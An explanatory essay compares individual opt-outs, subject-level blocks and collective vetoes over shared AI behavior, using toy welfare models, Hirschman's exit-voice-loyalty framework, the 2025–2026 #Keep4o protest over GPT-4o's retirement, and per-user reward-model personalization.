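# Individual Opt-Out versus Collective Veto over Shared AI Behavior

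## What is the difference between opting out of an AI behavior and blocking it for everyone?

A shared AI system is a model or product that affects many people and whose behavior a company sets centrally. Someone who objects to one of its behaviors can turn it off for herself or try to have it stopped for everyone. Opting out helps when the behavior bothers only the person using the system, but not when it affects her through someone else's use, because her settings don't change how the system behaves for them.

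A hypothetical photo-editing assistant has 1,000 users. They upload pictures and describe the changes they want, and the assistant chats cheerfully while it makes them. One user, Ingrid, dislikes the chatter. Another, Paula, does not mind it, but she fears that other users will alter pictures of her and share them.

### Opt-out, subject-level block and collective veto

A person opts out of an AI behavior when she stops it in her own use, or withdraws her own data, while others carry on. Ingrid opts out when she picks a brief, neutral style in the settings menu. Only her use changes, and only she spends a minute in the menu and gives up whatever she liked about the chattier style.

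A subject-level block is a rule that stops all users from generating or using one particular person's likeness, name or work. If Paula gets one, the assistant refuses to edit a picture of her, whoever uploads it. Paula requests the block and the company enforces it, which changes everyone's use in one narrow respect. Other users can no longer edit pictures of her, even to make a birthday card, and the company has to recognize her face.

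A collective veto lets one person or group stop an AI behavior for everyone. With one, Paula could make the company remove the editing function. All 1,000 users would then lose it, though most have presumably never seen a picture of her. Users of a commercial product do not ordinarily hold a veto. They can object and put pressure on the company, which can stop a behavior for everyone.

Companies and journalists say "opt-out" for both a user's setting and a depicted person's block. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for the image generator in ChatGPT, describes both kinds of control. Users can adjust the default behavior through personalization settings, and public figures who do not want the system to depict them "can opt out". A user's settings affect only her own results, while a politician's opt-out applies to everyone's, even if she has no account. Joanne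 Jang of OpenAI, whom BGR quotes, described an "opt-out list" for anyone the company's models can depict, which is a list of subject-level blocks under the definitions above.

The same document describes an opt-out list that replaced a broader block. OpenAI tried to prevent its earlier DALL·E image models from generating any image of a public figure. With the 2025 generator, it allowed images of adult public figures within its content rules, to leave room for educational, historical, satirical and political uses, and let individuals ask not to be depicted. This moved the burden of acting from the company to the person depicted. A company can keep that burden itself, as OpenAI did when it added a refusal for requests in the style of any living artist without requiring artists to apply.

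Meta's Muse Image, an image generator that the company launched in July 2026, gave the word "opt-out" a wider airing. At launch, users could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated picture. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), account holders received no notice when someone did so and had to opt out if they objected, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to do just that. Dent (2026), in *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures*, described the same setting as a block. The second word is the more accurate one. MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts* gives the label on the toggle, which begins "Allow people to create with and reuse your content", and the "people" in question are other users. An account holder who switched it off could still generate whatever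 she liked with Muse Image. Everyone else lost the use of her photos, though images they had already made stayed in existence. (Meta withdrew the tagging feature for all users three days after the launch, as Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) records.)

A subject-level control can also have degrees. Meta's help page *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* describes a setting that lets a person choose who may create media of her: everyone, only followers she follows back, or only followers she approves one by one. Some controls also cover people who have died. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said in October 2025 that estates could ask it to keep a dead person's likeness out of "cameos" in its video generator Sora, though it was unclear who would qualify as a public figure and whether requests would be decided case by case.

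### A simple model

Economists have a standard way of describing Paula's difficulty. An external effect is a cost or benefit that one person's use of a system has for someone else. Write bᵢ for the behavior that user i has chosen in her own use, on or off, and let vᵢ(bᵢ) stand for what that choice is worth to her. Let hᵢⱼ(bⱼ) stand for the harm that user j's choice does to her. Her welfare is then

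Wᵢ = vᵢ(bᵢ) − Σ hᵢⱼ(bⱼ),

where the sum runs over all users j other than i. An opt-out changes bᵢ and nothing else in the formula. It therefore suffices when every hᵢⱼ is zero. When some of them are not, she suffers a shared harm, meaning a harm that a person goes on suffering after she has opted out, because other people's use causes it.

These numbers, like the product, are invented. Suppose each user gains 1 from the editing function, and each of the 999 other users has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a picture that would harm Paula by 10. The expected harm to her is 0.01 per user, or 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 in total. If Paula uses the function herself, her net result is 1 − 9.99 = −8.99. If she opts out, she loses her own gain of 1 but faces the same expected harm, so she is worse off, at −9.99.

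That result does not depend on the size of the harm. In a product with only 50 other users, the expected harm would be 0.5, and by opting out Paula would still lose the 1 that the tool is worth to her without protecting herself from any of that harm. She does worse overall as the number of users grows, and past 100 other users the harm exceeds what the tool is worth to her. Opting out may still have some value as a protest, which falls under what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice, but the formula leaves that out.

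The same sum gives a different result for Ingrid. Suppose the chatty tone does her 1 unit of harm and a neutral tone does her none. The tone that other users choose for themselves does her no harm, so all 999 terms are zero. Her total is −1 − 0 = −1 with the chatty tone on and 0 with it off. Her own setting removes all the harm, so banning the chatty tone for everyone could not improve her total any further.

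Comparing the remedies for Paula requires a few more assumptions. Only Paula is at risk. Each of the others gains 1, of which 0.001 comes from editing pictures of her. Paula uses the tool for landscapes, so she loses nothing from a block on her likeness. The company enforces the block perfectly and for free.

| | Paula | Each of the 999 others | All 1,000 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing on for everyone | −8.99 | 1 | 990.01 |
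| Paula opts out | −9.99 | 1 | 989.01 |
| Subject-level block for Paula | 1 | 0.999 | 999.001 |
| Collective veto on editing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The veto helps Paula by 8.99, but the others lose 999 in total. The block helps her more, and the others lose 0.999 in total. The block would still be better than doing nothing as long as editing her pictures was worth less to each of the others than the 0.01 of harm that each imposes on her.

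With more people at risk the balance shifts. If 101 users were in Paula's position, the total harm would be 1,008.99, more than the 1,000 that the function is worth to everybody, and a veto would beat leaving things alone. Blocks for all 101 would still do better than the veto if the company could enforce them. The case for a veto is thus strongest where a narrower rule cannot work, for instance because nobody can tell in advance whom the pictures will show. (All of these totals assume that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, which many moral philosophers deny.)

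The model also adds harms together, but real harms may not be additive. One humiliating picture that spreads widely could cause most of the damage by itself, so a rule that stops 998 of the 999 other users may achieve very little. Paula needs a rule that binds all of them, arguably even more than a simple sum would imply.

### What economists mean by an external effect

The structure of the formula is old. In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe external costs as those an individual expects to bear from the actions of people he does not directly control. Buchanan and Stubblebine expressed this idea mathematically. As the economics blog Knowledge Problem summarizes their work, an external cost enters the individual's utility function negatively, as the h terms do here.

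There is less agreement about what those terms may include. Baltzly (2024), in *Two (Lay) Dogmas on Externalities*, reserves the economic concept of an externality for effects of an exchange on people who are not party to it. Paula's case qualifies because the exchange is between another user and the company. Baltzly objects to applying the concept to every effect that one person's conduct has on a bystander, because people who do so become too ready to call for state coercion. The same warning applies to product-wide bans. If Ingrid were irritated merely to know that other people enjoy the chatter, someone could enter her irritation as a positive hᵢⱼ and turn a matter of taste into an argument for a veto. The formula works with any number, so somebody has to decide what counts as harm before doing the sum.

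The opposite mistake is to assume, without checking, that a setting has no effect on others. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) treat the length, formality and technicality of a language model's answers as preferences that can vary from user to user, and Ingrid's complaint is about a preference of this kind. But they also point out that a personalized model can reinforce its user's biases and increase polarization, a negative externality. A setting that looks private may therefore affect others, which is one reason to limit personalization.

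The standard account also draws on the idea of public goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that economists usually call a good public if one person's consumption leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude others from it. National defense is the textbook case. People may want different amounts of it, but once a country has it they all get the same amount, and "one cannot 'opt out'" of consuming it. Similarly, people cannot opt out of a harm that spreads to everyone, or of a veto. When a company removes a function for all users, those who liked it have to go without it. A subject-level block avoids this problem because it protects Paula without affecting pictures of other people.

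The theory also explains why voluntary opt-outs are unlikely to add up to a block. Suppose all 1,000 users now put one another at risk. Each user's net payoff is −8.99 if everyone keeps the editing function on and 0 if everyone turns it off. But a user who turns it off alone gets −9.99, and a user who keeps it on alone gets 1. Each user is therefore better off by 1 keeping it on, whatever the others do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, as is the encyclopedia's two-person example, in which Bob and Sally would both like a radio station and each hopes the other will pay for it.

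### Harms that depend on seeing the output

A personal filter falls between a user's own setting and a rule for everyone. It hides certain material from the person who turns it on, so they see less of what other users' choices produce, but it doesn't restrict those choices. It helps to the extent that the harm comes from seeing the material.

Suppose that 0.004 of the 0.01 that each user imposes on Paula is her distress at coming across the pictures, and the other 0.006 comes from what her employer or neighbors think when they see them. A perfect filter removes 999 × 0.004 = 3.996 of the harm and leaves 5.994. If Paula keeps using the tool, she ends up at −4.994, which is better than −8.99 but still far below zero. The filter may even hurt her, since she could be the last to learn that the pictures exist. By contrast, a user who just finds AI-altered images unpleasant to look at is harmed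 only by seeing them, so a good filter removes all of that harm without making anyone else worse off.

In the encyclopedia's account of public goods, whether people can be excluded from a good can change with technology and with rights. Radio broadcasters once had no easy way to stop anyone from tuning in, but digital technology gave them one. A society could also, in principle, give people a right not to see white socks in sandals, though none seems to have done so. Similarly, a filter changes what technology lets a person avoid, while a subject-level block changes what others may do to her.

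Neither opting out nor blocking is complete in practice, and even an opt-out may cover less than the user thinks. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, Kane (2026) gives the example of a person who turns off geolocation on social media while her rideshare app keeps it on. Companies can combine data from several apps to fill in the missing location data.

### Two opposite errors

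One mistake is to block a behavior for everyone when an individual setting would solve the problem. If the company answered Ingrid's complaint by making the assistant terse for all 1,000 users, she would end up at 0, the same as if she had changed only her own setting. If the other 999 users each valued the chatter at 0.1, they would lose 99.9 in total, and Ingrid would be no better off than with her own setting.

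The other error is to offer an individual setting when only a block for everyone would help. The company might give Paula a switch that hides the editing button on her screen and tell her, truthfully, that she can turn the function off. If she turned it off, she would go from −8.99 to −9.99, and 999 people could still alter her picture.

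## What can users do when a shared AI system changes against their wishes?

People often begin to object to an AI system when the company changes it. When a new model replaces an old one overnight, a user who liked the old one has to accept the change, complain or leave. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about responses to decline in firms, organizations and states, provides the usual framework for these choices.

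### Exit, voice and loyalty

Exit, in Hirschman's sense, means that customers stop buying a firm's products or members leave an organization. Voice means that they stay, at least for the moment, and tell the management or some other authority what is wrong. Managers can learn about a decline from either one. Customers who exit don't have to argue with anybody, but managers can't tell from the lost revenue what the fault is. Customers who complain make more effort and usually say what the fault is. Opting out of a single behavior, as Ingrid did with the chatty tone, is a partial form of exit and about as uninformative, because the company can count the people who changed the setting without knowing why they did.

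Exit also has to come at the right speed. If every customer left at the first sign of trouble, the firm would collapse before it could fix anything, so Hirschman thought it needed some alert customers to warn it of the problem and some inert ones to keep it in business while it responded. If all the firms in an industry have the same defect, unhappy customers may just move from one to another. Each firm then replaces the customers it loses with its rivals' customers, and its revenue changes little. The same could happen with AI users if every major company retired its older models on a similar schedule.

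Hirschman argues that when a product's quality falls, the first customers to leave may be those who valued it most, because they notice the decline soonest and will pay more for something better. A price rise, by contrast, first drives away those who barely thought the product worth buying. His example is a public school that deteriorates while a good private school is available nearby. The parents who care most about education, and can afford the fees, move their children. They are also the parents who would have complained most effectively, so the school is left with parents who notice less or cannot leave.

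Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the photo-editing assistant starts to blur fine detail and only 50 of its 1,000 users can see it. If those 50 move to a more expensive rival, the company loses 5% of its customers, including everyone who could have described the problem. Hirschman concluded that a tight monopoly is sometimes better than partial competition, because demanding customers who can't leave complain instead. He also described a "lazy monopolist" who is glad to see such customers go. Similarly, he noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their political opponents to go into exile.

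Hirschman wrote that loyalty "holds exit at bay and activates voice". A person who is attached to an organization will put up with more before she leaves, particularly if she thinks she can influence it, and in the meantime she has a reason to speak up. The delay gives the organization time to recover, though the organization may not use it. Critics have also pointed out that loyal members sometimes keep quiet.

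People can leave some institutions without escaping their effects. Parents who choose a private school still live among people educated at the public school, so its quality continues to affect them. Hirschman applied this to public goods and what he called public evils, which a person can stop contributing to but must still live with. For Paula, exit has the same defect as opting out, and it may even make matters worse if it leaves one fewer critic inside.

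### When a complaint works

Hirschman's informal argument left it uncertain when exit strengthens voice and when it weakens it. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned the argument into a game between a citizen and a government, which applies equally well to a user and a provider. Before the game starts, the provider has taken away something worth 1 to the user and gained 1 by doing so. The outcome then depends on three numbers: E is what leaving is worth to the user, c is what she loses by complaining, and L is what the provider gains from keeping her.

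The user moves first. If she leaves, she gets E and the provider gets 1. If she accepts the change without complaining, she gets 0 and the provider gets 1 + L, since it keeps both the benefit and the customer. If she complains, she loses c and the provider moves next. If it gives the benefit back, she gets 1 − c and the provider gets L. If it ignores her, she makes the last move. She can leave, which gives her E − c and the provider 1, or stay, which gives her −c and the provider 1 + L.

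We can solve such a game by working backward from the last move. Suppose E = 0.3, c = 0.2 and L = 1.5. If the provider ignores her complaint, she will leave, because leaving gives her 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and staying gives her −0.2. The provider can foresee this, so it gives in, which brings it 1.5 instead of the 1 it would get by ignoring her. She can foresee that too, so she complains and gets the old product back, which gives her 0.8, compared with 0.3 from leaving and 0 from staying silent.

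Changing one or two of these numbers changes the outcome, with c at 0.2 throughout:

| Exit value E | Provider's value L | Provider's answer to a complaint | What the user does | User's payoff | Provider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | Gives in | Complains | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| −0.3 | 1.5 | Ignores it | Accepts in silence | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Ignores it | Leaves | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | Gives in | Leaves | 0.9 | 1 |

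In the second row, the provider values the user just as much as before, but she has nowhere better to go. She would stay even if ignored, so the provider would get 2.5 by ignoring her and only 1.5 by giving in. Complaining would lower her payoff by 0.2 and achieve nothing. In the third row, she can leave, but the provider gains more from the change than from keeping her. Voice therefore works only if the user can credibly threaten to leave and the provider depends on her. Even then, she may not use it. In the last row, the user's alternative is so good that she leaves without complaining, although the provider would have given in. The parents in Hirschman's private-school example behave in much the same way.

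Hirschman expected people who could not leave to be especially vocal, and he thought voice mattered most in that situation. Clark and colleagues argue that he had the logic backwards, because a provider has no reason to listen to someone who will stay regardless. They cite East Germany, whose citizens seemed loyal for decades. After the border between Hungary and Austria opened in May 1989 and gave them a way out, they filled the streets and the government yielded. Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean an attachment, but in Clark and colleagues' game it means only staying and accepting the loss, which people do because they are powerless. If a company hears no complaints about a change, its users may be satisfied, or they may have no way to leave.

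Successful protests are harder to explain with this game. In an extended version, the provider first decides whether to take the benefit. If it depends on users who could leave, it foresees that they would protest or leave, and it doesn't change the product. With full information, nobody protests. A company that removes something and restores it after an outcry must therefore have misjudged its users. Users can also misjudge the company and protest because they overestimate how much it needs them.

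Two of the game's simplifications matter for AI products. First, the player called "the citizen" may be a group that has already organized. One subscriber among millions has almost no leverage, and each can hope that others will complain. Second, a protest hurts the government equally whether or not it gives in, so the harm cannot affect its choice. But a campaign that lasts until a company gives in can affect its choice. Suppose that ignoring the user in the second row brought months of bad publicity that lowered the provider's payoff by 1.2. Ignoring her would then give the provider 2.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, less than the 1.5 from giving in, so it would give in even if she did not threaten to leave.

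### Leaving a community without leaving the company

Online, a company often loses nothing when users exit. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, note that Hirschman assumed many competing firms and few civic organizations, which is nearly the reverse of the internet. Interest groups there are easy to start and quit, and a handful of companies host most of them. Someone who leaves a discussion group in disgust usually remains a user of the platform. The company may even profit, because it can use what it learns about her from her departure to sell advertising.

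A menu of AI models lets users reject one model without leaving the company that provides it. A ChatGPT subscriber who dislikes the newest model can switch to an older one and keep paying OpenAI. This is convenient for her, but OpenAI loses no revenue from her dissatisfaction. If the older model is then removed, her next option is to stop using OpenAI's products altogether, which is much harder if she has built her work around ChatGPT.

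Speaking up has also become easier. A consumer campaign in Hirschman's day might have needed letters, a boycott or a famous activist, whereas a single widely shared post can now reach a company's management. Frey and Schneider distinguish this "affective" voice, which expresses and persuades, from "effective" voice, which has a binding result under known rules, as a vote does. Commercial platforms offer plenty of affective voice but very little effective voice. Affective voice can still be powerful, as when Reddit's moderators acted together and forced out the company's chief executive. But people who win a concession through pressure have no right to it afterwards. A formal collective veto, by contrast, would be a kind of effective voice.

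Users of a chat assistant are also more isolated than members of a forum, because each talks to the system in private and they have to find one another elsewhere. In August 2025, many did so on X under the hashtag #Keep4o.

### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer manner, for most users. Petitions and complaints began within hours. Within days, chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged them, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as a "legacy" option for paying users.

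*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the protest's hashtag. They came from 381 accounts and were posted from August 6 to 14. Two researchers read all the posts and sorted them by theme. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work, with some posts doing both. One user had lost a "partner" in a creative business without notice. Another had given the assistant a name and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." More than half of the posts fit none of the study's ten themes.

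Attachment and inconvenience can explain why people were upset, but Lai wanted to know why so many described it as a matter of rights. For this part of the study, a program searched the posts for listed words and phrases and graded each post from 0 to 3 by how strongly the post described a loss of choice, with words such as "forced" and "imposed" at the top of the scale. The program also marked which posts protested in terms of rights, consent and user choice, and which did so in terms of friendship, grief or betrayal.

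Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9% of the others. That makes it 1.85 times as common, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.68. The language of grief and friendship showed no clear difference. Sorting the posts by grade makes the pattern more specific:

| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Rights-based protest | Protest about the relationship |
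|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

These percentages are based on few posts. The 51.6% is 16 of 31 posts, the 14.6% is 6 of 41, and the headline figure of 27.7% is about 23 of 83. Without the 31 coercive posts, 7 of the remaining 52 contained rights-based protest, or 13%, slightly less than among posts that did not mention lost choice. The result therefore depends almost entirely on 31 posts, which may come from fewer than 31 people, since the average account posted about four times. Lai calls the apparent threshold suggestive.

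The design is also correlational, so it cannot establish that losing a choice caused anyone to protest about rights. Something else, such as a user's audience or how often she posts, could account for both. The two measures are close in meaning as well. Lai kept the word lists separate, but a person who writes that a company "forced" a model on her has arguably already begun to talk about her rights, so the figures may partly count the same attitude twice. The word search missed many posts that human readers would have counted, so Lai treats the estimates as rough lower bounds.

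### How well the theories fit

The protest fits Hirschman's account of loyalty rather well, except that many of these users were loyal to GPT-4o rather than to OpenAI, which they were furious with. Their loyalty still kept them from leaving. Lai found few posts about moving to another service and offers two reasons. ChatGPT had become part of people's work and study, which made it hard to leave in practice. And those who regarded the companion as inseparable from GPT-4o could not imagine rebuilding it with another company's model.

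This also explains why the most devoted users did not leave first, unlike the demanding parents in Hirschman's school example. Hirschman expected such people to leave first when a better and more expensive substitute is available, but for someone who thinks of a model as a unique individual, no substitute exists at any price. Still, posts with the hashtag #Keep4o leave out users who cancelled their subscriptions in August and never posted about it, so nobody can tell from these posts how many did.

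The protesters spoke up and OpenAI responded, whereas the exit-voice-loyalty game predicts that users who cannot leave will keep quiet and be ignored. Enough of them may have been able to leave. Any subscriber can cancel, at least one person in Lai's collection was thinking about getting used to Google's Gemini, and OpenAI could hardly tell from an angry post whether its author would go. The company may also have given up very little. L is measured against what the provider gains from the change, so if OpenAI gained little by withdrawing the old model from subscribers, even a modest number of cancellations could outweigh that gain. Finally, the protest may itself have hurt OpenAI, as in the variant of the game where bad publicity lasts until the company yields.

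OpenAI mentioned none of this in its explanation. When it announced that it would retire GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) wrote that a subset of Plus and Pro users had asked for more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to a newer model, and had said they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. This is closer to Hirschman's original picture, in which managers do not know what has gone wrong until customers tell them. A company has an obvious interest in presenting a retreat as attentiveness, but it is plausible that OpenAI did not expect people to miss the old model so much. In the extended game, a protest can succeed only if the company has made a misjudgment of that sort.

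### What the 0.1% figure measures

The concession lasted about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13, though it made no change at that time to the version for software developers. OpenAI said that newer models now offered the warmth and controls users had asked for, and that "only 0.1% of users" were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

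The second reason sounds decisive, but the figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted the model. OpenAI did not say which users it had counted. If it meant everyone who uses ChatGPT, the total included all the people on free accounts, who could not have chosen GPT-4o however much they wanted it. Imagine a product with 100,000 users, of whom 5,000 subscribe, and suppose that 100 subscribers pick the old model on a given day. That is 0.1% of all users and 2% of those who had the choice. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI's announcement does not include the share of users who pay.)

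A daily count also understates occasional use. If each person in this example used the old model once a week, 100 users a day would add up to 700 different people, or 14% of subscribers. The count also doesn't measure how much each person would lose. Someone who opened GPT-4o out of curiosity counts as much as someone who relied on it every evening, and anyone who had given up and left in August is not included.

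None of this proves that demand was high. Even 2% of subscribers would be a small minority, and OpenAI said that retiring old models let it concentrate on those that most people use. If many of the August protesters had since moved to newer models by choice, the company would have had less to lose by removing the old one (a lower L in the game). But we can't tell whether they had from a share of all users. It would be more useful to know what share of subscribers chose GPT-4o at least once in a month and how much they used it.

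### An option for themselves

The protesters wanted to keep using GPT-4o and did not try to stop other people from using GPT-5. One post in Lai's collection asks people not to "hate the 5", another complains about paying for a choice of models and getting only one, and a third says, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." In the terms used earlier, they wanted an opt-out from GPT-5, not a veto over it. Other people's conversations with GPT-5 did them little or no harm, so every hᵢⱼ was zero or close to it. Their position was therefore much closer to Ingrid's than to Paula's, despite their grief and talk of rights.

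The #Keep4o users still needed collective pressure, because no user can restore a model that a company has withdrawn. Ingrid could change the assistant's tone because somebody had built a setting for it, but the #Keep4o users had to campaign for their option, and OpenAI could take it away again. If OpenAI is right that maintaining old models takes effort away from new ones, keeping GPT-4o also hurt other users, though presumably each of them much less than a ban on GPT-5 would have.

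Their complaints affected people who had never joined the campaign. According to OpenAI, the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and their support for creative work. Some of the changes applied to every user of those models. The rest were settings for tone, warmth and enthusiasm, which a user who preferred a less warm assistant could leave unchanged.

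## When is a personal setting enough?

OpenAI's newer models have settings for warmth and enthusiasm, so one ChatGPT user can have a chatty assistant while another has a reserved one. Personalization lets one system behave differently for different users. Where it works, users don't have to agree on how the assistant should behave, and nobody needs a veto. Sometimes it fails because a company has designed the setting badly, which the company can correct, but some conflicts would remain even with a perfect setting.

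### How one model can behave differently for different users

A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and each choice depends on the text before it. Suppose Ingrid saves the instruction "Keep answers short and skip the small talk." The company's software can place that sentence at the start of each of her conversations, where it can affect the model's replies. Other users may have different instructions or none, but they all use the same model. A memory feature, such as the one OpenAI gave ChatGPT in early 2024, adds text saved from earlier conversations.

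*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes personalization as a small change to a formula. An ordinary model gives the next word a probability of p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), which depends only on the words so far. Personalization adds the user, Uᵢ, so the probability becomes p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ).

A selectable personality can work the same way, except that the company writes the instruction and the user picks it from a menu. This saves her some effort but limits her to the styles the company has thought of. Instructions also have limits. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Gârbacea (2026) notes that a model can take in only so much text at once, and that instructions change its manner more easily than its reasoning.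 A company can go further by training a small set of extra parameters for each user and leaving the rest of the model alone. Gârbacea cites a system that runs thousands of these add-ons on a single graphics processor, so the computing power needed may be manageable.

### Giving each user her own weights

Companies often train chat models using a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. Usually a single reward model represents everyone's preferences. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) uses a method that gives each person their own reward model without training a large program for each one.

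The method starts with people who compare pairs of answers, and the software records who preferred which. From these choices it learns K shared components, v₁ to v_K. Each component scores an answer on one dimension along which people's preferences vary. The software also learns a list of K weights for each person. Person n's score for answer x is then

Rₙ(x) = wₙ₁v₁(x) + wₙ₂v₂(x) + … + wₙ_Kv_K(x).

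People make mistakes and change their minds, so the method assumes that a person usually chooses the answer with the higher score, but not always. The probability that she prefers x to y is

e^R(x) / (e^R(x) + e^R(y)),

which is 50% when the scores are equal and rises as x pulls ahead. The software adjusts the components and weights together until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

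When a new user arrives, the components stay fixed and the software estimates only her K weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per user were enough. A company could then generate several answers to her question and show her the one that ranks highest under her weights.

Freedman tested the procedure on simulated people, using six components from a moral psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The estimated weights ranked between 86% and 91% of answer pairs in the same order as the true weights. This checks the method but is not evidence about real users, whose preferences may not reduce to six numbers.

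### Why an average leaves the minority worse off

Freedman's simulated 21st-century group was 70% progressive and 30% conservative. On average, the progressives gave care a weight of 1.2 and authority a weight of −0.4, and the conservatives gave them 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose that users ask whether to follow their parents' advice about a career, and that the model can give three answers. All three score 1 on care and 0 on the four other values. They score −1, 0 and 1 on authority. (The question and answers are invented, but the weights are Freedman's.)

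A single system for everyone might use the average weights, which are 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.08 for care and 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.07 for authority.

| Answer | Progressives (70%) | Conservatives (30%) | Average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust your own judgment | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.15 |
| Weigh both views | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.08 |
| Defer to your parents | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.01 |

The averaged system gives everyone the same answer, to trust their own judgment, which is the progressives' favorite and the conservatives' least favorite, instead of the compromise. With individual weights, the progressives still get an answer worth 1.6 to them, and the conservatives get one worth 1.5 instead of 0.1. Gârbacea calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people are better off and nobody is worse off. The conservatives would gain nothing more from a veto on the first answer, since they no longer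 receive it.

Personalization also stops groups from competing over the default. Without it, if conservatives made up more than about 36% of users, the average weight on authority would become positive, and the system would tell everyone to defer to their parents. Nearly two-thirds of users would then get the answer they like least. So when everyone gets the same behavior, each group has a reason to want more of its own members among the people whose ratings train the model.

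Pooled data can hide the conflict. The probability formula implies that 69% of the progressives would choose the first answer over the third, while 80% of the conservatives would choose the third. About 54% of the whole group would choose the first, which looks like near-indifference even though most of these users have a fairly clear preference.

We can't compare the scores between people because, as Freedman points out, multiplying all of one person's weights by the same positive number leaves her ranking unchanged. The table therefore shows that each conservative prefers the third answer, but not that her gain is bigger than somebody else's loss. We don't need that comparison to argue for personalization, because personalization leaves nobody worse off.

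Freedman, however, uses the weights to choose one answer for everybody rather than a different one for each user. In the full procedure, a "jury" of personal reward models ranks the candidate answers and a voting rule picks the winner. The same weights can therefore serve a personal setting or a collective decision.

### When a veto becomes unnecessary

A personal setting can replace a veto only if the system can behave differently for different users. A system can vary the length of its answers from user to user, but it can't do the same with the allocation of donated organs, one of the uses of AI that Freedman mentions. A kidney goes to one patient whatever anyone's settings are, so people who disagree about how to allocate kidneys have to settle on a single rule.

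The behavior must also affect only the user. Kirk and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a user might acceptably want a rude or sarcastic assistant. The rudeness affects only her if nobody else reads what the assistant writes, but if she uses it to answer customers' letters, it reaches people who never chose it, and some of the harm terms in the earlier formula are no longer zero.

The remaining conditions concern the quality of the setting:

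| The setting has to be | A case that meets the condition | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The assistant asks each new user which style she prefers | The company puts the switch in a submenu and never mentions it |
| Cheap | Ingrid spends a minute in a menu | A user has to repeat her instruction in every conversation |
| Lasting | A saved instruction still works after the company replaces the model | OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers and removed it six months later |
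| Separate from the rest of the service | A user turns off memory and keeps the assistant | A user can avoid memory only by closing her account |

A company can fix any of the failures in this table by offering a better setting, so users who suffer from them have reason to demand one, but not yet to take the behavior away from others. No setting can fix the organ or customer-service cases, which need a rule that binds more than one person. Even then, a full veto may do more harm than it prevents, as it did in Paula's case.

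Changing the defaults can also take more than a minute in a menu. Gârbacea notes that a user may be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once, so that the default is wrong for her on all three. Kirk and colleagues worry that minority communities will have the most adjusting to do, since the defaults suit them least. They also point out that users who correct a model do unpaid work for the company.

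### How many people change a default

A personal setting helps only the people who use it. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, 300 of them conservative. It makes the progressives' favorite answer the default and lets the conservatives switch to a different one. If all 300 switch, the conflict is over. If only 5% do, 15 people benefit and the other 285 keep getting the answer they like least.

For some software, it is realistic to expect about 5% of users to change their settings. The designer Jared Spool once asked people to send him the settings file from their copy of Microsoft Word. Several hundred did, and fewer than 5% had changed anything. Automatic saving was off by default, and users he interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a good reason.

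Defaults affect more serious choices too. In an experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003, 42% of participants said they would be organ donors when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. Both results are old, and the second comes from a hypothetical choice in a survey, but they suggest that a company can't assume people will look for a setting just because it would suit them.

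Few figures show how many people change the default settings of AI products. The closest is OpenAI's figure of 0.1% for daily use of GPT-4o. Apart from the problems described earlier, it measures the use of one old model, not how many people had changed a tone or written an instruction. The #Keep4o campaign shows at least that some users care a great deal about leaving the default, but they are presumably unusual. A person who is mildly annoyed every day may never open the settings menu.

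People may leave a default alone because they like it, because they haven't noticed the alternative or because they trust the company to have chosen well. The number who change it is therefore a poor measure of how many are unhappy with it. A system can avoid this problem by learning preferences from conversations without asking, which saves users effort but requires more information about them. Gârbacea warns that software can infer a person's politics, health or sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences, so saving effort this way may reduce users' privacy.

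### Whose ratings shape the default

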